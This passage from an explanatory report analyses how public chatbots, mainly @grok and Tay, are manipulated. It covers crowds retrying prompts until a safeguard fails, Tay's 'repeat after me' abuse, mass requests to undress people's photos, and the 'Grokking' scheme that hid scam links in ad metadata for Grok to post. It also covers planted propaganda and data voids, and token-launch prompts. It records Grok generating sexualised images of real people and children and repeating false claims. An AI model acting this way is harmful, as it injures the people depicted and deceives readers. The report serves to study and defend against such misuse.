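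The same argument has since reached the courts over a more serious matter, Grok's sexualised images of real people. In January 2026 X's safety team announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. In July xAI sued a user from South Carolina and described Grok in its complaint as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, replied that Musk's marketing had encouraged people to expect such images. According to Singh (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, the state is suing Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff.

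xAI gives Grok standing instructions on how to treat the media and political controversy, and changing a few words in them can shift its answers. The New York Times compared versions of Grok and found that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to more than half of the newspaper's questions to the right. Because xAI has this much influence over what the account posts, "neutral tool" is a poor description of Grok in the text cases, and xAI can't blame every bad post on the user who prompted it.

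### What the attacker gains

Thousands of people have probably posted false accusations against Elon Musk on X. The users in August 2026 had put theirs in their bios, where few people would have noticed it. The accusation became international news when Grok repeated it, because Musk's own chatbot was now accusing him. Headlines attributed the accusation to Grok, and none named the users who wrote it.

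People can attribute a chatbot's words to the company behind it even when the user's request is public. After Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls in December 2025, a user told it to write a "sincere apology". It produced one, signed "Sincerely, Grok", with an admission that the image might have broken US law. The Daily Beast covered this under the headline *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, which presented the apology as an admission by the company.

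xAI has made this confusion more likely by using the same account for official statements. It published its apology of July 2025 as @grok, the name under which the model answers strangers all day. Willison, quoting the technical explanation, credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". If an experienced developer has to write "presumably", an ordinary reader has little chance of telling a company statement from a reply that someone has coaxed out of the chatbot. An attacker could exploit this with a fake announcement, which would be far more believable than a call for assassination.

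The attacker can also screenshot the reply. The screenshot can leave out the request, and it remains available if xAI deletes the original. Grok's flattering posts about Musk have disappeared from X, for instance, but PC Gamer notes that 404 Media and Rolling Stone preserved some of them. Forging a screenshot would be easier than hijacking the account, but anyone who looked for the post wouldn't find it. Journalists can open the link to a real reply while it lasts, and other users can often repeat the trick to show that it works.

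Finally, the attacker can deny responsibility. Someone who asked Grok to read out a profile can claim they were curious or testing it. Anger also tends to be aimed at the chatbot and its owner. Stancil talked of suing Musk and X over a plan that another user had requested, and the court orders in Turkey targeted Grok's posts and account.

Denying responsibility is least effective with X itself, which has records of who tagged the chatbot and can suspend them. Under its January 2026 rule, X treats a person who prompts Grok to produce illegal content like someone who uploads it. That may deter people who want to keep their accounts, but it would do little to deter an attacker with a disposable one.

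## What happens when many users prompt the same chatbot at once

A single user can get a chatbot to post harmful text, but many users prompting it at once can do more harm. With more attempts, someone is more likely to find a prompt that triggers a rare failure. Because requests and replies are public, everyone else can then copy the wording that worked. The harm also adds up across requests, so the total can't be judged from any one of them.

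### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain harmful request 999 times in 1,000, so one attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%. If n attempts are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a safeguard works 99.9% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000, and 95% over 3,000. It will therefore probably fail at least once if 1,000 users each try once, and one failure is enough for an attacker who only wants a screenshot.

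The formula depends on the number of attempts, not on how many people make them, so one user could make all 1,000. At the median reply time that Wack and Warren measured in early 2026, a user who waited for each answer would need more than 16 hours. A thousand people making one attempt each could finish in about a minute, and a limit on requests per account would hardly slow them down.

Copies of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, because whatever makes the chatbot refuse a wording once will probably make it refuse the same wording again. In the extreme case, each wording either always works or never does. If one wording in 1,000 works and 1,000 people each write their own, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If they all paste the same wording, the chance is 0.1%, but success produces 1,000 harmful replies. The average number of harmful replies is one in both cases.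 Real chatbots are less consistent than this, because their answers to the same request vary and the surrounding threads differ.

People on social media can try different wordings until one works in public, and then others can copy it. The formula describes only the search for the first success. After that, the number of harmful replies depends on how many people copy the wording and how soon the operator blocks it.

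In the two best-documented cases, Microsoft's Tay and the image requests to @grok, users quickly found prompts that worked. Both chatbots complied often enough that the crowd mattered mainly because it spread the request and multiplied the harm.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how Tay was soon posting racist and abusive messages, and how Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 90,000 tweets, or nearly 6,000 an hour, far too many for employees to check before they went out.

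Many of the worst posts came from a simple function. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user wrote next, so anyone who heard about the function could dictate a post. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the user got the remark by using the repeat function.

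A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to Public Radio Tulsa (2016). In Microsoft's later apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a call on the anonymous message board 4chan to flood Tay with abuse. Neff and Nagy cite a technology writer who found users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, sharing screenshots of their conversations with Tay and explaining how to make it repeat offensive statements. A blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), also found evidence of this trick on 4chan's politics board.

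Not everyone who abused Tay was part of a plan, though. BuzzFeed News reports that other people, including the user in its example, noticed what was happening and joined in. Walker (2016), in Reason magazine, doubted that the abuse was coordinated. Most likely some users organised on the boards while others copied what they saw on Twitter, but the reports don't give the size of either group. Microsoft also had a reason to stress coordination, because an "attack" makes the company seem less at fault than a function that repeats anything.

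The crowd did influence how Tay behaved. Microsoft had built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, its popular chatbot in China, which had not caused comparable trouble. Neff and Nagy attribute the difference partly to Twitter's culture of pranks and harassment, and note that the Chinese networks are less public.

It is less clear whether Tay learned to be abusive or only repeated what people told it. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and BuzzFeed News concluded that Tay had absorbed users' hate speech and begun to produce it unprompted. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that repetition explains the abuse. It quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied users' words.

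Repetition can't explain every offensive tweet. flyingpenguin itself quotes an exchange, first reported by the Guardian, in which someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied, without being told what to say, that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Tay could have learned this from abusive users that day or from its training before launch. Microsoft's internal records might show which.

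How much a crowd could do with Tay depends on whether the chatbot learned from users or only repeated their words. If it only repeated, each abusive post needed its own request, and the abuse would have ended when the requests did. If it learned, a crowd could change what it told people who had asked innocent questions. A crowd might have a similar effect on @grok without any learning, by planting posts in a thread or in its search results.

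### The requests to undress people in photographs

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking @grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in revealing clothing. A user would reply to someone's photo with a few ordinary words, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

The Indian news site The Quint searched X for the start of the trend. The earliest recent request it found Grok fulfilling came from an account in Canada on 17 December, but there may have been earlier ones because X's search can't find deleted posts. Requests increased on 27 December, when one user was making them under several other people's posts. According to The Free Press Journal's *Put Her In A Bikini*, several people at first asked Grok to alter their own pictures, often as a joke or to get attention. Others then asked it to alter pictures of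 strangers.

On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) that used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

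Other factors besides Musk's post probably contributed. Deepfake Watch reports that X had launched an image-editing button in late December, and cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts in ten minutes to undress women in images. News coverage may also have drawn in more people. Dawn's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026) notes that Reuters and other outlets were already documenting cases around the new year.

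Four groups of researchers and journalists estimated how many of the images were sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and her colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures.

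| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | One 24-hour period in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
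| CCDH, in The Decoder | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The estimates are closer than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, or roughly 43% of all images, close to the New York Times figure of 41%. CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million comes from whose images were counted. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised.

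Indicator gives Oh's figure of 6,700 as a daily count, but it is probably an hourly one. A rate of 6,700 an hour is about 161,000 a day, which is close to the New York Times estimate of 200,000 a day on average. A daily count of 6,700 would be about 30 times lower than that estimate.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and, from that, estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

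None of the four totals counts victims. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, and Indicator observed that adult content creators seemed responsible for a sizeable part of the visible feed. One person could also appear in many images.

### How the request spread and what X restricted

Each public reply showed other users what to ask for, whose photo to ask about and what Grok would produce. Someone who saw a reply could repeat the request under another photo within seconds, without technical skill. The Free Press Journal describes an Indian woman who found that a stranger had made a sexualised image from her profile picture by tagging Grok with a short request under her post.

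People could already make such images elsewhere, but it took more work. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a single reply replaced all four steps. Using a private tool also leaves no public example for others to copy.

The paywall for image requests took effect on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country. By then, governments in several countries had begun investigations.

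Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private.

### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied what Grok's account was still producing between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused them research access, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies page at random times. They collected just over two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers were able to analyse 50,041 of those.

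A language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture gives 2.94%. The daily share peaked slightly above 6%, but cases appeared throughout the period.

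The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the restrictions reduced the problem. CCDH counted any sexualised image, including people in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request from a user. Fontana and colleagues also had no comparable data from before the restrictions. The 3% is not Grok's rate of compliance either, because the sample contains only conversations in which Grok made an image and leaves out requests it refused outright. The p in the formula remains unknown here.

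Confirmed cases made up only about one in 1,300 of the Grok conversations collected, so someone reading its replies at random would seldom have seen one. Individual requests could also look harmless. Three-quarters of the confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of change, such as to clothing, pose or background, and Fontana and colleagues note that many small edits seem innocuous on their own. The harm is easier to see when the cases are considered together and from the targets' perspective. Most cases (85.9%) had only one target, and 80.9% of all targets presented as feminine. Private individuals made up 22.7% of targets, but this figure is unreliable because the model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time when researchers checked it.

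A few persistent users were responsible for many of the harmful replies. The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active alone accounted for 20.3%.

### Coordination and imitation

In coordinated prompting, many users agree to send a chatbot similar requests. In imitation, people see a request work and try it themselves. Both can produce a sudden burst of nearly identical requests, so timing and wording are not enough to tell them apart. A message recruiting people beforehand, or signs that one person controls many of the accounts, would be better evidence of coordination.

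The posts on 4chan and 8chan are evidence that some of Tay's users coordinated, but others seem to have imitated what they saw on Twitter. The image requests look mostly like imitation. They began with scattered users, some of whom were altering their own pictures, and multiplied after one of the most famous people on X posted an example. Conger and colleagues describe users flocking to the site but don't describe a group directing them. Some users may have swapped tips in private, but they didn't need to, because anyone could read a working request on X.

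Political figures were among the targets. AI Forensics found public figures in 6% of its images, about a third of them political, and politicians made up 5.3% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified. Donald Trump appeared in 20 conversations. These counts are not evidence that any party or government organised the requests. Showing that would require evidence of a connection between the users who made them, such as the message-board posts that linked some of Tay's abusers.

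## How blocked links and planted claims are published through the chatbot

Scammers and propagandists can get a chatbot to publish a link or a false claim under its own name. They put the link or claim where the chatbot will find it and ask a question that it ought to answer, such as where a video came from or whether a story is true. This avoids giving the chatbot something to refuse, as a call for murder in a profile or a request to undress someone would.

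### The Grokking scheme

On 3 September 2025, Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, described on X how scammers were using Grok to publish links that X did not allow in advertisements, a technique he called "Grokking". X allows text, images and video in promoted posts, but not links, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections*.

The scammers first paid X to promote a video, usually with adult content as bait. X's advertising review should have stopped these videos, and Tal called it a mystery that they got through. Promotion gave the scammers a large audience, but they couldn't put a link in the post's main text because X blocks promoted posts that have one there, as the crypto news site ForkLog explains.

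They therefore put the link in the small "From:" field below the video player, which X apparently did not scan. Tal wrote that X did not scan for malicious links at all. If he was right, X limited where advertisers could put links but did not check where the links led, so the scammers only had to find one place that the limits did not cover.

Someone then replied to the ad and asked Grok where the video came from. A filter for prompt injection would not have flagged this question, which an ordinary viewer might well ask. Grok read the "From:" field and replied with the full address as a clickable link. Nothing seems to have checked the address before Grok posted it, and the advertising rule did not stop it because Grok's reply was an ordinary post.

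This is an example of a confused deputy. The scammers could not put a link in an ad, but Grok could post one underneath and did so for them. They didn't need to inject instructions, since the hidden text was only a web address.

Guardio told The Hacker News that the links led through dubious advertising networks to malware that steals information and to fake versions of the CAPTCHA tests that check whether a visitor is human. The addresses seemed to belong to a single traffic distribution system, which sends each visitor to one of many possible pages. Guardio also said that such links can be used to earn money, so the people who placed the ads may have been selling visitors to other criminals.

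### What Grok's reply added

The reply mainly added a working link under a post that already had an audience. The link also came from an account that readers had some reason to trust, and Tal stressed that X's own systems treated the account as trusted too. A link from the scammers' own account would have looked more suspicious.

Tal also thought the reply improved the link's standing with search engines and its "domain reputation", which is how automated systems rate a web address's trustworthiness. The reports include no measurements of this, but it was probably the smallest benefit because social networks usually mark users' links so that search engines give them less weight.

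The Hacker News mentions hundreds of thousands of impressions from paid promotion, and Tal referred to a post with millions. These figures count ad views, not views of Grok's replies or clicks on the links. Only some viewers would have opened the replies.

The scammers made up for this by posting in large numbers. Within a few days Guardio found hundreds of accounts using the technique, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, which implies at least tens of thousands of posts in total. Guardio thought the operation looked "very organized".

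### How X responded

Tal reported the technique to X. X suspended accounts, but Guardio said they seemed to post non-stop for several days first. *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, said on 5 September that fixes were under way, but X does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. The alert also said the scammers asked Grok the question from a second account, so suspending the advertiser would not necessarily remove the account that tagged Grok.

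In late December, the Chicago television reporter Knowles (2025) warned viewers about the scheme in *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links*. Local news often covers scams late, so this is only moderate evidence that the scheme still worked then.

It is unclear whether the scheme worked in 2026. The paywall X introduced in March would hardly have deterred people who were already paying to promote videos. Scanning the "From:" field would have been far more effective.

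A chatbot company's website could also make a malicious link look trustworthy. ForkLog notes that hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok had earlier appeared in Google and other search engines. In principle, a scammer could get a chatbot to write helpful-looking instructions that include a malicious link, then make the conversation public. Anyone who found the conversation through a search would see the company's name in the web address.

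### How a planted claim gets into an answer

A false claim can reach readers in much the same way as a hidden link. Suppose a propagandist invents a story that a president bought a particular yacht with stolen aid money and publishes it on a dozen websites. A user sees the story on X and asks @grok whether it is true. Grok searches for the president and the yacht, finds mostly the planted pages, and may base its answer on them.

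Lawfare, a national security publication, describes false stories that accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of using Western aid to buy a superyacht called "My Legacy", a villa in Tuscany, and a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Honest journalists have no reason to mention the yacht's name in connection with Zelenskyy, which leaves a gap in reliable coverage that researchers call a data void. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten leading AI models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

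A propagandist may not need a website to get claims into Grok's answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Grok cited individual X posts, unlike the other three chatbots tested. Its sources included journalists from the Russian state broadcaster RT and pro-Russian influencers who often spread RT's material. A chatbot that excluded RT's website could therefore still pick up RT's claims from someone's post.

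An attacker can also put the false material in the post they ask the chatbot about. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes an X account, labelled as parody, that posted fake New York Post headlines in September 2026 and tagged Grok. One headline was about a terrorist slashing a Jewish teacher. In the caption, the account claimed that the teacher had faked the attack, and it asked Grok for a yes or no. The photograph in the post came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation.

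Answering "yes" would have endorsed the accusation against the teacher, and answering "no" could still have suggested that the attack was real. To answer well, Grok would have had to reject the question and explain that the headline was fake.

The account also posted a picture of Moss Cass, a former Australian cabinet minister, with a fake headline about abortion, gay sex and marijuana, and asked Grok to begin with "the religious background". Even an accurate answer could have served the attacker, because Grok would have publicly linked Cass's religion to policies that the intended audience presumably disliked. It is unclear how often Grok complied.

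### Errors that nobody planted

Grok also gets things wrong when nobody has tampered with its sources. The best evidence comes from DFRLab's study of Grok's own posts about the Israel–Iran war. Grok published about 450,000 posts between 12 and 15 June 2025. DFRLab used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

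DFRLab examined an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which its uploader presented as Tel Aviv's. The video had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. He then tagged Grok himself, and its answer contradicted him. Users then tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

Grok's answers varied, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some answers also said that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

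The video was fake, but nobody seems to have planted material to make Grok believe it. Grok misread the images and sometimes connected them with a real missile attack on the airport in May. It made a similar mistake with an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings, which it judged authentic partly because CBS News and CNN had accurately reported strikes.

An attacker can still exploit such errors by asking repeatedly and sharing only the answer they like. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, asking three times would give a 67% chance of at least one confirmation, and asking five times would give an 84% chance.

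DFRLab also found that Grok gave contradictory answers about whether certain accounts belonged to the Iranian state. It called an account named Daily Iran Military official in one reply and unofficial in another. Anyone running a convincing imitation of a government account could keep asking Grok until it called the account official.

But Grok was more consistent about a post with over four million views, which claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's answers, and all of them said that Grok could not verify the claim.

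The airport video also shows how quickly new text can change Grok's answers. The Community Note appeared by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some answers still called it real. A website or an ordinary post can also influence an answer, without the vetting that a Community Note goes through.

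### The fake stories about Senate candidates

Two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a likely AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it on the first day. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. Almost 24 hours later, NewsGuard found Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

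The article does not list Grok among the chatbots that failed. It also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots or simply benefited when they picked up a video meant for people.

About a week later, a similar story claimed that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. Lead Stories found that a one-minute news segment about the accusation, supposedly from a Cleveland television station, was fake and had AI-generated audio. The Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026) described videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

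*Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (Unger, 2026) recounts that NewsGuard was the first to attribute the Brown story to Storm-1516. When Unger, a journalist, asked Grok about the accusations, it correctly told him that they were a Russian fabrication. He still accused Grok of promoting them, but he describes X showing users the posts and Grok correcting only those who asked.

Grok's reply to him listed over three million combined views for four accounts spreading the story and about 5,000 for two posts debunking it. These figures may be wrong, but a large gap is plausible. Even if a chatbot answered every question correctly, that would do little for people who never ask it about the story.

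Timing may partly explain why Grok did well on Brown. NewsGuard had probably published its findings by the time Unger asked, so Grok could find a correction. The chatbots that failed on Talarico were answering in the first day, when there was less to contradict the video. Because both the timing and the chatbots differed, the two cases do not show that Grok is more reliable.

### Whether propagandists target chatbots deliberately

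Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat propaganda. Some think propagandists are flooding the web to get their claims into models' training data or search results, a tactic known as large language model (LLM) grooming. Others think chatbots mostly fall back on poor sources where good ones are missing.

Much of the argument is about the Pravda network, nearly 300 websites that look like news outlets and spread the Kremlin's claims. A NewsGuard audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

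There is some evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer with asylum in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to The Daily Declaration (2025), citing NewsGuard's research. The network also seems to publish too much for human readers. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts its output at 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day. But neither the remark nor the volume shows that the tactic works.

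Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. They repeatedly asked four chatbots, including Grok, 13 questions from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support disinformation.

They also criticised NewsGuard's audit for withholding its full set of questions, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their main argument was that if grooming worked, the Pravda links should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, nearly all of them appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia.

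This is good evidence that the network had not changed the models' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because a data void explains how a false claim gets through but gives little indication of whether anyone intended it. A propagandist who understood search would choose narrow subjects with little competition, and the links would then appear just where Alyukov and colleagues found them. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially.

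Maristany de las Casas found Russian state media or other sites linked to the Russian state in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links came from the Pravda network. Overall, such sources appeared in answers to 11% of neutral questions and 24% of questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view, though Grok cited roughly the same number whatever the wording. He concluded that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

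Later audits are inconclusive. Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had become more vulnerable to Russian propaganda in 2026. It repeated Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers to typical users' questions and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In earlier audits, it had cited such media 4% of the time. But the 15% is three answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and the apparent increase could be due to chance.

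Their article also cites Marc Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, who suggested that news coverage exposing the Pravda network may have helped it, because search engines can rank a site higher when many other sites link to it, even to warn readers about it.

The highest figures come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, which studies disinformation, asked Claude and a model from the French company Mistral only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude repeated a contested or false claim, sometimes with a warning, in 70% of its answers, and Mistral's model did so in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral's model in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

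GDI also tried excluding 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. Those sites had appeared in 30 of 34 answers and now appeared in only one, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claim barely changed. The test was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that once a claim has spread to other sites, a chatbot can find it without visiting the original site.

Chatbots did better in a more ordinary test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment, run with NewsGuard, in which six chatbots, including Grok, each answered 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. On average, they debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. They cited state-aligned media about as often as search engines did.

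| Audit | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Ten AI tools | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | Supported a Kremlin falsehood | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 from four chatbots | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Marchl and colleagues | 20 from Claude | Repeated a Kremlin falsehood | 15% |
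| NPR | 180 from six chatbots | Did not fully debunk a state-backed falsehood | About 25% |
| GDI | 128 from each of two models | Repeated a contested or false claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

The audits reached such different results largely because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures. The highest failure rates come from questions chosen because good sources were missing. NPR also cites a working paper by Wack, which found that AI tools made more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. These findings support the view that data voids are the main weakness, whoever creates them.

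Operators have also made chatbots more willing to answer. In NewsGuard's regular audits, the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Excluding refusals, the 2024 share was about 26%, so the end of refusals could explain roughly half of the increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) names web access as another cause, although web access also made the chatbots more accurate on some questions.

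Chatbots sometimes cite planted sites, though the same planted claim can get past one chatbot and not another. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, cited a site that claimed eight million had. The site belonged to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. In the experiment with NPR, ChatGPT responded to a question about the petition by noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

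Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users are unlikely to see planted claims, because someone must first ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. That is a good argument about private chats, which these audits mostly tested. It is much weaker for @grok, because a propagandist can publish the false story, ask @grok the specific question that leads to it, and let everyone else read the answer.

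## How AI accounts are led to name and promote crypto tokens

Someone promoting a crypto token may only need a chatbot to suggest a name, while a propagandist has to get it to repeat something false. In March 2025, traders spent millions of dollars on tokens that had little to offer except a connection with Grok.

### How a post becomes a token

A crypto token is a tradable digital asset recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People hold and send tokens using blockchain accounts called wallets. Many new tokens are memecoins, which are based on a joke or trend and give holders no share in any business.

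Clanker, a program launched in November 2024, lets people create a token for free by writing a social media post. A user tags @clanker on the social network Farcaster and gives a name and a short trading symbol, called a ticker. A language model determines whether the user is asking for a token. If so, Clanker's software creates 100 billion units on a blockchain called Base and replies with a link for trading them. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) counts 280,678 memecoins launched this way by 5 June 2025. Only about 10% of them appeared in the transactions of Farcaster users' wallets, which suggests that most attracted little interest among Farcaster users.

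People can trade the token immediately because Clanker also sets up a liquidity pool. This is a stock of two assets, here the new token and the cryptocurrency ether, that a program trades with anyone. Buyers put ether in and take tokens out, and sellers do the reverse. The program sets the price from the amounts in the pool, so every purchase raises it and every sale lowers it. Clanker locks the pool's starting stock permanently, so the token's creator can't withdraw it.

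In the simplest kind of pool, the two amounts multiplied together always give the same number. Suppose a token has a supply of 100 million, and its pool holds 10 million of them and $10,000 worth of ether. The price is $10,000 divided by 10 million, or $0.001, which gives the whole supply a value, or market capitalisation, of $100,000. If someone spends $10,000 worth of ether on the token, the pool will hold $20,000 worth of ether and 5 million tokens. The price rises to $0.004 and the market capitalisation to $400,000.

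A purchase of $10,000 has therefore added $300,000 to the market capitalisation, yet the pool has only $20,000 to pay everyone who wants to sell. Clanker's pools use a more complicated formula, but a token's market capitalisation can still rise by far more than buyers have spent. Manipulators take advantage of this. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price and found clear evidence of manipulation in 82.6% of them, including small, strategic purchases that pushed up the pool's price. The peak memecoin values in news reports are therefore poor measures of how much money anyone made.

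A memecoin has no earnings, so people mostly buy it hoping to sell it for more later. Anything that makes it better known can bring in buyers. Maitre, Pugachyov and Weigert found that between 2018 and 2022, cryptocurrencies performed better on days when unusually many Twitter posts mentioned them, and on the day after. The same-day result could partly reflect people posting about a price that had already risen, but that is less likely to explain the next-day result.

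A token's price can jump just because it happens to share a name with an AI company. When Elon Musk announced xAI's chatbot Grok in November 2023, a token called XAI rose 175% before falling back, according to Fortune (2023). Musk had just said that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency.

### The DebtReliefBot launch

Bankrbot is an automated account on X that carries out crypto transactions when users tag it, and it creates tokens through Clanker. The Chinese-language crypto news site BlockTempo (2025) reports that on 7 March 2025, the day @grok began answering tags, an X user called domin asked Grok to suggest a name for a token and told Bankrbot to launch it once Grok had replied. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, with the ticker DRB. In the reply that ForkLog (2025) quotes, Grok called the name and ticker "short, memorable" and suited to the bot's financial focus, but did not advise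 anyone to buy the token.

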